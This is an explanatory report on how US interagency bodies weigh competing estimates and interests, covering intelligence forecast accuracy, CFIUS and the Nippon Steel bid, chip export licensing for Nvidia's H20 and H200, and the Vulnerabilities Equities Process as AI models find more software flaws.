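According to the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014), the 1957 report estimated that 46 million Americans would die if air defences were on high alert, instead of 85 million. In 1958 the staff still expected the United States to come out of a nuclear exchange ahead. By 1963 they found that neither country could escape very severe damage, even if the United States struck first, and President Kennedy concluded that there was a nuclear stalemate. Nobody could check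 these estimates against a real war, but the president could compare each annual report with the last.

Members could be left out of important work even though the membership was fixed. In 1959 the staff prepared a special study of which Soviet targets to threaten that led to the first unified US plan for nuclear war. The study was so secret that regular members, such as the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, took no part in it.

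The title of a January 1960 CIA memorandum, *Recommendations Regarding the Continuation of the Net Evaluation Subcommittee* (1960), indicates that officials there were already discussing whether the subcommittee should continue. Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, eventually had it abolished, arguing that this would make the government's work more efficient. The National Security Archive calls him "turf-conscious" and says a key problem was that the subcommittee had prepared a report he disliked. Both reasons may have mattered, since the reports had also become repetitive. Because a directive had created the subcommittee, McNamara needed to persuade only the president, and a presidential memorandum of 18 March 1965, listed in the LBJ Presidential Library's *NSAM # 327* (1965), discontinued it.

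### Measured accuracy

Iraq is a single case, and failures are easier to remember than successes. To judge how good intelligence assessments normally are, researchers need many forecasts with known outcomes. Few agencies keep such a record, partly because their analysts seldom use numbers. An exception was Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, where two teams covering the Middle East and Africa took part in a long study (Yirka, 2014, *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*).

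*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts with numerical probabilities, taken from reports produced between March 2005 and December 2011. One gave a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. Subject experts determined what had happened in each case.

The analysts put 94% of the forecasts on the correct side of 50%. The researchers also used a stricter measure, the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04. The analysts averaged 0.074. Someone who gave the events' overall frequency as every forecast would have scored 0.240.

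When the analysts' probabilities were off, they were mostly too cautious. Mandel and Barnes corrected for this by replacing each probability *f* with *f*ᵃ / (*f*ᵃ + (1 − *f*)ᵃ), which pushes it towards 0 or 1 when *a* is greater than 1. The best fit was *a* = 2.2, which turns a forecast of 75% into one of about 92%. The typical gap between stated and actual frequencies fell from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points, although the researchers measured this improvement on the same forecasts they had used to fit the correction. The analysts were most underconfident on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers.

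One reason for caution is that Barnes had worked at the secretariat. Another is that the main results leave out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts, because their outcomes were ambiguous, and forecasts that used only words such as "could" or "might". When the researchers put these two groups back with middling values, the score worsened slightly, to 0.090 and 0.097 respectively.

*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a later study by the same researchers, examined 3,622 forecasts and found no support for the idea that they were accurate simply because the questions were easy. The reports' key judgements, for example, were as accurate as the other forecasts. But the researchers could translate only 2,013 of the forecasts into numbers, and nobody can score the rest in the same way.

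The Canadian results suggest that professional analysts can forecast well, but they do not show whether negotiating a text between agencies makes the forecasts better or worse. Stastny and Lehner's *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (2018) addresses that question more directly. It compares US intelligence reports with an internal prediction market, in which intelligence staff traded on the outcomes of future events and the price served as a probability. The reports mostly lacked numbers, so analysts who had not written them estimated the probability each one implied. The market was significantly more accurate than these estimates.

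A reply, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, found a problem with the comparison. The analysts who read the reports had also made their own forecasts, which were as accurate as the market's. After reading the reports, they did marginally better than the market. The probabilities they attributed to the reports also closely tracked their personal opinions, so the study's results may reflect the analysts' own views more than the reports. The objection seems strong, and it suggests a simple remedy, which is for agencies to put numerical probabilities in the reports.

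The evidence that discussion helps is better. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) describes a two-year forecasting tournament in which 743 participants made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. Training in probability and working in teams that shared information each predicted greater accuracy. Teams did about 10% better than people working alone, according to Pharmacy Times' *Teams better than individuals at intelligence analysis, research finds*. Team members could argue with each other and still enter separate forecasts, whereas agencies coordinating an estimate have to agree on common wording.

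### Three estimates behind one phrase

Suppose three agencies must judge whether a new AI model crosses a danger threshold, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help. The government's testing office puts the chance at 15%, defence intelligence at 30% and the signals-intelligence agency at 60%. They eventually agree to write that there is a "realistic possibility" that the model crosses the threshold.

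All three can sign this because, in everyday English, "realistic possibility" fits each of their estimates. But on British analysts' published scale, the PHIA Yardstick, the phrase means roughly 40% to just under 50%, and none of the three estimates falls in that range.

| Agency | Estimate | Phrase on the Yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Testing office | 15% | Highly unlikely |
| Defence intelligence | 30% | Unlikely |
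| Signals intelligence | 60% | Likely or probable |

The average of the three estimates is 35% and the median is 30%, both of which the scale would call "unlikely". Whether the minister reads "unlikely" or "realistic possibility" could change the decision. If delaying the model has a downside of 40 units, on whatever measure the minister prefers, and would avert a harm of 100 units, delay is worthwhile only when the chance of that harm exceeds 40%. A minister who knows the scale would lean towards delay after reading "realistic possibility", but would release the model after seeing the average.

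Vague wording of this kind misled President Kennedy in 1961. The US Joint Chiefs reviewed the plan for the Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba and put its chance of success at about 30%, but their written advice to Kennedy said only that it had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, said he had expected readers to understand this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as encouragement.

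Reporting the average instead would correct the number but hide why the agencies disagree. The signals-intelligence agency's estimate may be higher because it gave the model better tools and more attempts. If so, the other agencies might move towards 60% once they saw its results, and the average of 35% would be too low. Or its estimate may be higher because it wants control of the model. The minister would learn more from two sentences giving the range, 15% to 60%, and naming the further test that would do most to narrow it.

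### When three agencies rely on one test

Suppose that all three agencies say 30%. Their agreement is strong confirmation if each tested the model separately, but not if they all read the same test report, because any flaw in the test would then affect all three estimates.

The size of the effect follows from a standard formula. Suppose that *n* estimates have errors of the same typical size, with variance *s*², and that the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the error in their average is then *s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. If the estimates were fully independent, it would be *s*²/*n*. The group is therefore worth as much as this number of independent estimates:

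*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If three agencies' errors have a correlation of 0.8, their estimates are equivalent to 3/2.6, or about 1.15, independent estimates. If each agency is typically wrong by 20 percentage points, averaging three independent estimates would reduce the typical error to about 11.5 points. With a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces it only to about 18.6 points.

Adding agencies that rely on the same test barely helps. If all 18 US intelligence agencies agreed because of that test, they would count as about 1.23 independent views, and no number of agencies could bring the figure above 1.25. Nobody knows *r* exactly, and the agencies' errors will differ in size. But a chair can find out which tests and sources each agency used, and can ask for a different test instead of another agency's agreement. If separate tests reduced the correlation to 0.2, the same three agencies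 would count as about 2.1 independent views.

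## How do interagency committees weigh security against trade and investment?

An intelligence committee finishes its job when it agrees on an estimate. Other committees must also act on an estimate, and a company's business may depend on what they decide. In the United States, one committee reviews foreign purchases of American companies, and a series of committees settles disputes over which technology American companies may sell abroad. The Treasury chairs the first and Commerce chairs the others, and both departments also have a duty to promote business.

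### The foreign investment committee

An executive order created the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) in 1975. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026), Congress wrote the review process into law in 1988, when Japanese firms were buying US defence suppliers. Congress gave the committee a statutory basis in 2007, after a company from the United Arab Emirates tried to take over operations at six US ports. A 2018 act extended the committee's authority to some minority stakes and to land near military bases.

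CFIUS has nine voting members. Title 50 of the U.S. Code names seven: the attorney general and the secretaries of the Treasury, State, Defense, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security. An executive order adds the US Trade Representative, who negotiates trade agreements, and the head of the White House science office. The labor secretary and the Director of National Intelligence are nonvoting members. Commerce has a permanent seat on CFIUS but no regular seat on the National Security Council.

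The treasury secretary chairs the committee and picks an agency to lead each case. That agency, normally working alongside the Treasury, negotiates any conditions with the companies and later checks that they comply. If a foreign firm wanted to buy a maker of radar parts, for example, the Defense Department would be a natural choice to lead.

The Director of National Intelligence writes a separate analysis of the threat, normally within 30 days after the committee accepts a case. The analysis must include the views of the relevant intelligence agencies and identify gaps in what they know. The statute gives the director "no policy role" beyond supplying this analysis, and requires the committee to protect the analysis's independence. A sale can also affect the intelligence agencies themselves, for instance if the company makes their equipment. The director may describe such effects in a second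 document, which helps keep them out of the threat analysis.

The protection covers only part of the judgement. The committee must assess threat, vulnerability and consequences. Under its regulations, the threat is the buyer's intention and ability to do harm, the vulnerability is the weakness that the American business would expose, and the consequences are the damage if the buyer exploited that weakness. The voting members have to agree on the whole analysis, and the statute preserves each department's authority "to represent its own interests before the Committee". In 2018 Congress ordered CFIUS to write rules for members with a conflict of interest to step aside, but a department's ordinary mission hardly counts as a conflict, because the members are there to represent it.

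Officially, CFIUS considers only national security, so a buyer gets no credit for promising thousands of jobs. In practice, commercial considerations can influence members' judgement of whether a risk is serious and whether conditions would remove it. They can also enter through the definition of security. The statute lets the committee consider whether domestic industry can meet defence needs, and an argument about that can closely resemble an argument for protecting a domestic producer.

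### Deadlines and disagreements

A company can start with a short declaration, which CFIUS must answer within 30 days, or file a full notice. The statute sets these limits for a notice:

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Committee comments on the notice or accepts it | 10 business days, if the companies concede that CFIUS has jurisdiction |
| Intelligence director's threat analysis | 30 days from acceptance |
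| Review | 45 days from acceptance |
| Investigation, if needed | 45 more days |
| Extension in extraordinary circumstances | 15 more days |
| President's decision, if the case goes that far | 15 more days |

The longest route takes 120 days from acceptance, four times the early-access period in Executive Order 14409. It can take longer because the clock stops when Congress fails to fund the government and starts over if the companies withdraw their notice and file a new one.

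A single member can force an investigation by telling the chair that a purchase threatens national security and that nobody has dealt with the threat. A member with an unresolved concern must recommend a remedy, which may be to suspend the purchase, impose conditions or refer it to the president. Members who prefer an alternative must justify it in writing.

When CFIUS cannot decide whether to recommend blocking a purchase, it must send the case to the president. Clearing a deal over a member's objection is difficult because the chair and the lead agency have to certify to Congress that no national security concerns remain unresolved. The law firm Linklaters says that, for this reason, CFIUS works very hard to reach consensus.

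CFIUS has more power than a purely advisory body. It can suspend a purchase during its review and impose conditions, but only the president can prohibit a purchase. To do so, the president must find that there is credible evidence the buyer might act to impair national security and that other laws are inadequate. Courts cannot review those findings.

### How cases end

In its annual report for 2025, CFIUS counted 140 declarations and 207 full notices. It cleared 92 of the declarations and asked for a full notice for 36 others. It investigated 114 of the notices. Cases that finished at the investigation stage took a median of 91 days from the start of the review, so the committee usually needed all the time allowed for review and investigation.

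Companies withdrew 61 notices, mostly to get more time to consider CFIUS's terms after it told them that their deal posed a security risk. They refiled 51 of the notices and abandoned ten deals, seven of them because CFIUS could find no adequate safeguards or the companies would not accept the ones it proposed.

The committee attached measures or conditions to 25 notices, including 15 deals that it cleared under a formal agreement. These agreements may require a company to keep certain operations in the United States, separate its computer networks or guarantee supplies to the government. President Trump decided two of the cases filed that year.

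Over ten years, companies filed 2,263 notices, counting refilings of the same deal, and presidents made nine decisions, about one for every 250 notices. Most of the weighing therefore happens in negotiations over conditions. A committee of departments with opposing interests can do this fairly well because the parts of a sale can be negotiated separately. The Treasury can preserve the investment while the Defense Department gets a locked laboratory and an American security officer.

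These figures don't show whether CFIUS judges risks accurately. If a president blocks a purchase, nobody learns what the buyer would have done with the company. The Canadian intelligence forecasts could be scored because each had a known outcome, but the threat analyses for CFIUS go to the intelligence committees of Congress and are largely hidden from outside researchers.

In 2025 the Treasury, which chairs the committee, set up an office of scientists, engineers and data specialists to examine foreign investments. The office should help the Treasury test a lead agency's technical claims, but it also gives the Treasury more influence over the facts on which the other members vote.

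### Nippon Steel's bid for US Steel

Nippon Steel, Japan's largest steelmaker, announced in December 2023 that it would buy US Steel for $14.9 billion. US Steel's mills were important to Pennsylvania, which both parties hoped to win in the 2024 presidential election. The United Steelworkers union opposed the sale. Opponents warned of job cuts, and Nippon Steel promised no layoffs or closures at unionized plants before the union's contract expired in September 2026, according to IndustryWeek's *Biden Blocks US-Japan Steel Deal*.

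President Biden came out against Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel in March 2024, nine months before the committee finished its work (CBS News, *Biden will decide on U.S. Steel-Nippon Steel deal after panel fails*). Vice President Harris and Donald Trump also opposed it. KEYT, a California television station, reported that these statements frustrated senior officials on the committee and made it harder to review the deal on its merits. Officials can expect their report to have little effect when the president receiving it has already taken a public position.

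In September 2024 CFIUS let the companies refile, which moved the deadline past the election. Nippon Steel made three revised proposals to address the committee's concerns, but a letter of 14 December showed that the agencies still disagreed, according to The Japan Times (2024). On 23 December the committee told the companies that it had not reached a consensus and had referred the case to Biden (U.S. Steel, *U. S. Steel Statement on CFIUS Referring Decision on Pending Transaction*, 2024). Press reports at the time named the US Trade Representative as the main opponent of the deal, while other agencies doubted that a Japanese owner would endanger national security.

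The commercial case was that Nippon Steel would bring investment and technology to ageing mills, and that a stronger company under allied ownership could compete better with China. Treating a close ally's leading steelmaker as a danger would also strain diplomatic relations.

The security case was that a foreign owner might cut American production in a downturn to protect plants in its own country, leaving the United States short of steel in a crisis. It had little to do with spying or sabotage. Linklaters noted that US Steel had no apparent supply contracts with the government, and that the concern was the long-term survival of American steelmaking. On 30 December Nippon Steel offered the government a veto over capacity cuts, but only for ten years, and the committee had already sent its report to the president.

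Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel in January 2025. He called a strong, domestically owned steel industry "an essential national security priority", according to Thompson Hine's *Biden Blocks the Proposed Sale of U.S. Steel to Japanese-Based Nippon Steel* (2025). Trump, who had also opposed the sale, then ordered a new CFIUS review and allowed the purchase in June. In return, the companies signed a national security agreement that gives the government rights in US Steel, including a permanent "golden share" with a veto over moving production abroad.

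The reversal is better explained by the two presidents wanting different things from the steel industry than by the new terms. Trump preferred investment under government control to American ownership. The buyer, the mills and the alliance with Japan were the same in June as in January. Supporters of the process could argue that it worked, because the second agreement had no ten-year limit and so answered the main objection to the December offer. A president might reasonably accept one and refuse the other. But the committee could have negotiated a permanent veto in 2024 if Biden had shown any interest in approving the sale.

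That was a political choice, and the intelligence director's threat analysis could not have settled it. A separate estimate is most useful when members disagree about facts. A published version can also show the public that members disagree about something other than facts, but the government did not publish one here.

### How an export-licence dispute reaches the president

The Commerce Department licenses exports of technology that has both civilian and military uses. President Clinton's *Executive Order 12981* (Federal Register, 1995) set out the procedure for disputes. It lets the State, Defense and Energy departments review any application. It originally gave the same right to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which became part of the State Department in 1999. In his message to Congress, *Administration of Export Controls*, Clinton (1995) said he wanted to make licensing more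 efficient and transparent for exporters while protecting national security.

If the departments disagree, the dispute can rise through three committees, all with a Commerce chair:

| Stage | Who decides | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial processing | Commerce refers the application to the other departments | 9 |
| Departmental review | Each department recommends approval or denial | 30 |
| Operating Committee | The chair, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints | 14 |
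| Appeal | Any reviewing department | 5 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote of assistant secretaries, with Commerce in the chair | 11 |
| Appeal | Any dissenting department | 5 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote of cabinet members, with the Commerce Secretary in the chair | 11 |
| Appeal to the president | Any dissenting department | 5 |

The steps add up to 90 days, the order's limit for resolving an application or sending it to the president. The count can pause while Commerce waits for information from the exporter. Commerce, State, Defense and Energy vote, while the intelligence agencies and the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part without a vote.

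Two amendments in 1996 changed the rules for particular goods. One required the Operating Committee to decide by majority vote on certain commercial satellites and jet-engine technology, instead of leaving the decision to its chair. The other brought the Justice Department into encryption cases, where police had an interest in being able to read messages.

The review board is older than the rest of this procedure. Bush (1991), in *Executive Order 12755*, traced it to a 1970 order and kept the Commerce Secretary as its chair, with the secretaries of State and Defense as members. Congress has since endorsed the 1995 procedure without requiring it. The U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls* section records only "the sense of Congress" that licensing should be consistent with it, so a president can change the procedure with a new order.

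Suppose Commerce, State and Energy want to approve the sale of a machine tool, but the Defense Department thinks it will end up in a missile factory. If the Operating Committee's chair approves the licence, a Senate-confirmed Defense Department official has five days to appeal in writing. If the department loses again, the Secretary of Defense has to sign the next appeal personally, and then another to the president. The department can keep appealing without support from the other agencies, but doing so takes effort and uses up goodwill, so no secretary will do it for many machine tools.

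In the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an unresolved objection delays a purchase, and the members who want it to proceed must satisfy the objector or explain themselves to the president. Export licensing puts the burden on the department that objects, which must keep appealing if it is overruled, and a department that misses its 30-day deadline counts as having no objection. Both systems let a minority take its case to the president, but exporters benefit when officials run short of time.

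The licensing order also has no equivalent of the intelligence director's separate threat analysis. Intelligence officials can speak at the meetings, but they do not have to write an independent estimate before the departments vote. The Commerce Department collects the departments' views and chairs every stage, while other parts of it help American companies sell abroad.

There are good reasons for Commerce to chair the export committees. It knows whether a foreign competitor already sells an equivalent product, in which case a refusal would only move the sale elsewhere. A Defense Department chair would have the opposite bias, because it would be blamed for a dangerous export but lose nothing from a needless refusal. The Treasury has a stake in foreign investment similar to Commerce's in exports, but someone outside the Treasury writes the threat analysis, and another department usually shares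 the lead. The export committees rely mainly on appeals to keep their chair in check.

### Nvidia's H20 chip

Export controls affect AI mainly through chips, although in 2026 the US government also applied them to a model. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed the H20 chip for China to fall within the limits the United States had set in 2023. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 there, because of the risk that the chip would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia recorded a charge of $4.5 billion for inventory and orders it could no longer use.

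Three months later the policy changed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, and in July the company announced that the government had assured it of licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. He also linked the decision to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the chip as something to bargain with in trade talks. Lutnick and Bessent, whose departments chair the licensing and investment committees respectively, both defended the sale partly as trade policy.

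Twenty security specialists and former officials wrote to Lutnick that month, asking him to reverse the decision. They pointed out that the H20 was slower than Nvidia's best chips at training new models but very good at running finished ones, and that running models was becoming more important to AI progress. They also warned that the Chinese military could benefit.

Commerce began to issue licences in August. Trump then confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. Whatever its legal basis, such a payment is bad for the licensing process, because the government would earn money by approving sales that it must judge for safety.

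Public accounts of the H20 decision mostly describe trade talks with China and meetings between Nvidia's Jensen Huang and the president. Licence files are confidential, so outsiders cannot see whether any department formally objected or how far an objection went. Nvidia's announcement in July shows that the company had been promised licences before Commerce issued them.

### The H200

The H200 is a much stronger chip than the H20. US export rules measure a chip's total processing performance, roughly the number of trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. The H200 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, for a score of about 15,800, compared with about 2,400 for the H20.

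Nvidia had first hoped to sell China a version of its newer Blackwell chips. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Lutnick had all advised Trump against allowing this before he met President Xi Jinping that autumn. Lutnick's advice shows that a Commerce Secretary won't always favour the exporter, even though a department's interests make some conclusions easier to reach.

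On 8 December Trump announced that he had told Xi the United States would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. Reuters reported later that month that Commerce had sent licence applications to State, Defense and Energy, which had 30 days to respond. In January 2026 Commerce replaced its presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. The department required tests by an independent laboratory in the United States and limited sales to China to half the volume sold to American customers.

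The departments went through the first stage of the formal process only after the president had promised Xi the sales and announced the result. Because the president also hears the last appeal, an official who wanted to refuse the sales altogether would have had to appeal to him. The departments could still influence the conditions. The Financial Times reported in February that Commerce had finished its analysis while the State Department was pressing for tighter restrictions. Less is known about what Defense and Energy advised.

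Supporters of the sales argue that an export ban gives Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, a captive market. Chinese developers would then write their software for Huawei's chips, and Huawei would have the income to improve them. Nvidia would have less money for research, and the United States would lose influence over the technology that other countries use. Supporters also argue that American developers would keep their lead if the sales went ahead, because the H200 is older than the Blackwell chips.

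Opponents reply that a shortage of computing power is one of the main constraints on Chinese AI developers, and that more chips would let them train and run better models, including military ones. They also doubt that sales would create lasting dependence, since the Chinese government wants its own chip industry and could use American chips until domestic ones are good enough.

Much of this dispute depends on how many comparable chips China can make and how soon. If Huawei can supply most of the demand within a year or two, a ban gives up sales for only a short delay. But if its output stays low, each imported H200 adds computing power that China would otherwise lack. Intelligence analysts and chip engineers could estimate China's future output before anyone discussed magnets or a share of the revenue.

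After the August licences, Nvidia reported about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025, compared with $4.6 billion for the quarter that ended in April, before the licence requirement stopped further deliveries. Chinese authorities had discouraged companies from buying the chip and questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws, but Nvidia denied that there were any. In February 2026 the company said that the US government had approved small quantities of the H200 for Chinese customers, but that it had earned nothing from them and did not know whether China would let the chips in.

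## How does the US decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret?

The US government sometimes learns of a flaw in widely used software before the software's maker does. It can tell the maker, who can then repair the flaw for everyone, or keep the flaw secret and use it to break into the computers of foreign governments and criminals. It can't do both for long, because a repair that protects American hospitals also protects those targets. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) is the interagency procedure for making this choice. It is the closest existing procedure to what a government would need for a dangerous AI capability, because several departments with quite different interests have to judge the same technical discovery.

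Keeping a flaw secret is risky because a tool that exploits it can leak. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack used a hacking tool leaked from the National Security Agency (NSA) to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile* (2024) uses WannaCry and NotPetya, another 2017 attack, to illustrate the risks when the government uses such tools, and especially when it buys them.

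### A procedure that agencies ignored

The government wrote the first charter for the process in 2010 and kept its existence secret until 2014, according to Zetter Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. In 2014, researchers found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that encrypts web traffic, and Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about it for at least two years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence denied this and, to support its denial, revealed that the government had a formal process that favoured disclosure.

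The office did not mention that agencies had failed to follow the process from 2010 to 2013. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, later said that the NSA had been reviewing only its own discoveries, and that the results weren't reaching the National Security Council. So for three years there was little actual interagency review, much as the council's procedures were largely ignored during Iran-Contra.

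A redacted version of the rules came out in 2015, but the White House still would not explain how it balanced intelligence against security. The Intercept's *Ex-White House Officials Criticize Vague Rules Around Disclosure of Hacking Tools* (2016) reported that former White House officials argued this silence was eroding public trust in the government. In November 2017 the Trump administration published most of a new charter.

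### How a case moves through the board

Under the 2017 charter, an Equities Review Board decides whether to disclose a flaw. Its ten members represent seven departments (State, Treasury, Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, and Commerce), the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the Office of Management and Budget. The NSA takes part as part of the Defense Department, and the FBI as part of the Justice Department.

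The charter made the White House cybersecurity coordinator, or an equivalent successor, the director of the process. The successor clause soon mattered, because National Security Advisor John Bolton abolished the coordinator's post in May 2018. The NSA, as secretariat, circulates the cases, arranges the discussions and keeps the records.

| Step | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | The agency that holds the flaw describes it and recommends disclosure or secrecy | As soon as practicable |
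| Notice | The secretariat informs the other members | 1 business day |
| Response | Members with an equity accept or oppose the recommendation | 5 business days |
| Discussion | Experts from the disagreeing agencies look for a consensus | 7 business days |
| Decision | The board decides any case still in dispute | Monthly meeting, or sooner if urgent |
| Disclosure | The submitting agency informs the software's maker | 7 business days if possible |

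If the board can't reach a consensus, it votes on a preliminary decision. That decision becomes final unless a member with a stake in the case contests it through the National Security Council's regular committees. As in export licensing, it is up to the losing agency to appeal.

The board also has options between telling the maker and telling nobody, such as warning only selected organisations or limiting how the government itself uses the flaw. If it keeps the flaw secret, it must reconsider that decision every year. If the government learns that criminals or a foreign state are already exploiting the flaw, members have one business day to decide whether to disclose it.

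### Arguing from the same list

The charter also lists four groups of questions that members must consider. The right-hand column below shows which departments are likely to know most about each group.

| Group | Examples of the questions | Who would know |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive | How widely do people use the product? How likely are adversaries to find the flaw? Will the maker issue a repair, and will enough users install it? | Homeland Security, the Treasury, Energy |
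| Intelligence, law enforcement and operational | How valuable is the flaw against important targets? Is there another way to get the same result? | NSA, CIA, FBI |
| Commercial | What would it do to relations with industry if the government's knowledge came out? | Commerce |
| International partnership | What would it do to relations with other countries? | State |

Suppose the NSA wants to keep a flaw that gives it access to a foreign ministry's email. Without an agreed list of questions, it could tell the other agencies only how valuable the intelligence is. With the list, it must also say whether it could read the email another way. If the Treasury objects because American banks run the same software, the Treasury must say how many do and how quickly they would install a fix. Each agency can still favour its own interest, but the others know which facts it must provide.

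The questions on the list have no assigned weights, so two members can agree on every answer and still vote differently. The answers may also be inaccurate. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, told Zetter that even software makers struggle to estimate the risk from a flaw because they don't know how many medical devices or banking machines contain their code. She doubted that the government could do better.

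### One page of results

In the White House's *Improving and Making the Vulnerability Equities Process Transparent is the Right Thing*, Rob Joyce, the cybersecurity coordinator who released the charter, promised annual figures. He predicted "breathless claims" of massive stockpiles of flaws and expected the figures to disprove them.

Congress later required annual reports on the process, in a section of GovInfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. The Director of National Intelligence must tell the congressional intelligence committees how many flaws entered the process, how many the government disclosed and how many it excluded from review. The report is classified, but a public appendix must give the number of flaws disclosed and the number known to have been fixed.

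The first public figures appeared only as the Biden administration was ending, about seven years after Joyce's promise. The government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Of these, 29 were new cases and 10 were flaws it had kept secret in earlier years. The number repaired was "unknown" because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information. The law also calls for appendices going back to 2018, but the office had published no others when Zetter wrote.

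Officials had earlier claimed that the government disclosed more than 90% of the flaws it reviewed. If that rate held for the 29 new cases, the board kept at most three new flaws secret that year. At that pace, it would have taken more than three years to accumulate the ten older flaws. The board may have been clearing a backlog, or it may have once kept more flaws secret than officials implied. The appendix omits the number of flaws withheld, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. A percentage also counts every flaw equally, so an agency that disclosed nine trivial flaws and kept one in software used by most banks would have a disclosure rate of 90%.

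The missing repair figure may matter more, because the board has to predict whether a maker will repair a flaw. If the intelligence agencies never check whether the maker did, their officials can't find out whether their predictions are accurate.

An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who published the appendix, told Zetter that the public also doesn't know how often agencies with offensive missions outvote defensive ones, or how many final decisions follow an appeal. Neither figure would reveal anything about a particular flaw, so it is hard to see why the government needs to keep them secret.

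### Exemptions, secrecy and the NSA's stake

Critics object most to the exemptions. Flaws that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement are not reviewed, and neither are some that foreign governments share. Agencies must still report these cases to the board's chair and tell the other members how many they have excluded. Congress receives annual reports on flaws that intelligence agencies buy from commercial sellers, though the reports may be classified, according to CounselStack's *United States Code · Title 50*.

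The practical argument for the exemption is that some sellers and allies would otherwise refuse to share what they know. But Zetter explains that a seller asks for such an agreement when it wants to sell the same flaw to other customers. The exemption therefore covers flaws that others may well already have. These flaws have the strongest case for disclosure under the charter's defensive questions.

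Critics also often object to the NSA's role as secretariat, since the NSA loses a tool whenever the board discloses a flaw it uses. Joyce, who had run the NSA's hacking unit, responded to suspicions of bias by pointing out that departments with protective missions sit on the board, as do State and Commerce. According to *After the Flood*, by Jason Healey and Daniel (2026), the NSA also has a duty to protect government systems, and its hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to disclose them. Still, the secretariat keeps the records anyone would need to judge the process, and another agency with the same security clearances could do that work.

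Joyce rejected calls for the government to disclose every flaw, which he said would be "unilateral disarmament". Rivals would go on collecting flaws, and American disclosures would be unlikely to fix the same ones, because nobody knows which flaws rivals have. He also disagreed with those who want to disclose nothing, saying that withholding every flaw was not a responsible position.

### The PATCH Act

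On 17 May 2017, five days after WannaCry began, members of both parties introduced a bill to put the process into law. U.S. Congress' *PATCH Act of 2017* (2017) would have created a Vulnerability Equities Review Board. According to FCW's *What the PATCH Act doesn't do* (2017), the Department of Homeland Security would have led the board, and its members would have included the heads of the CIA, the NSA, the FBI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Commerce Department. The bill also listed criteria for disclosure and gave oversight roles to Homeland Security's inspector general and an independent privacy board.

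The bill would have moved the lead to the Department of Homeland Security, whose main interest is defence. That would have removed one bias and possibly introduced another, since the department gains little from successful spying. The House version died in committee, as LegiScan's *US HB2481* (2017) records, and the Senate version did not become law either. The charter the White House published six months after the bill was introduced met some of the demand for openness, but left the president free to change the rules.

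Only the reporting part of the process is set by statute. An intelligence agency that significantly changes how it selects flaws for review must tell the intelligence committees within 30 days, but does not need their consent. Healey told Zetter that he could easily imagine the Trump administration making secrecy the default. Under current law, the public might learn of such a change only from a drop in the annual count, if the government published that count.

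### When AI models find the flaws

The 39 disclosures in 2023 are very few compared with the number of flaws found in 2026. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos found 231 critical or important flaws in a single Microsoft product, according to company slides described in ProPublica's *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever*. Publicly recorded flaws of all kinds rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Google figures reported in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Healey and Daniel argue that this increase requires changes to the process.

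Most of these flaws never reach the board because companies find and fix them without involving the government. But agencies can use the same models to search for flaws themselves, and a board that meets monthly can't debate thousands of cases, so someone has to sort them first. The government's new AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, which coordinates repairs with industry, is preparing for hundreds of thousands of reports. Attackers had exploited only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026 by the end of August. Jay Gazlay, an official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, said in October that most flaws "can be safely ignored", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. In the VEP, each agency decides which of its own flaws meet the threshold for review. As the numbers grow, this early sorting could decide more than the board does, without that being visible in the board's votes.

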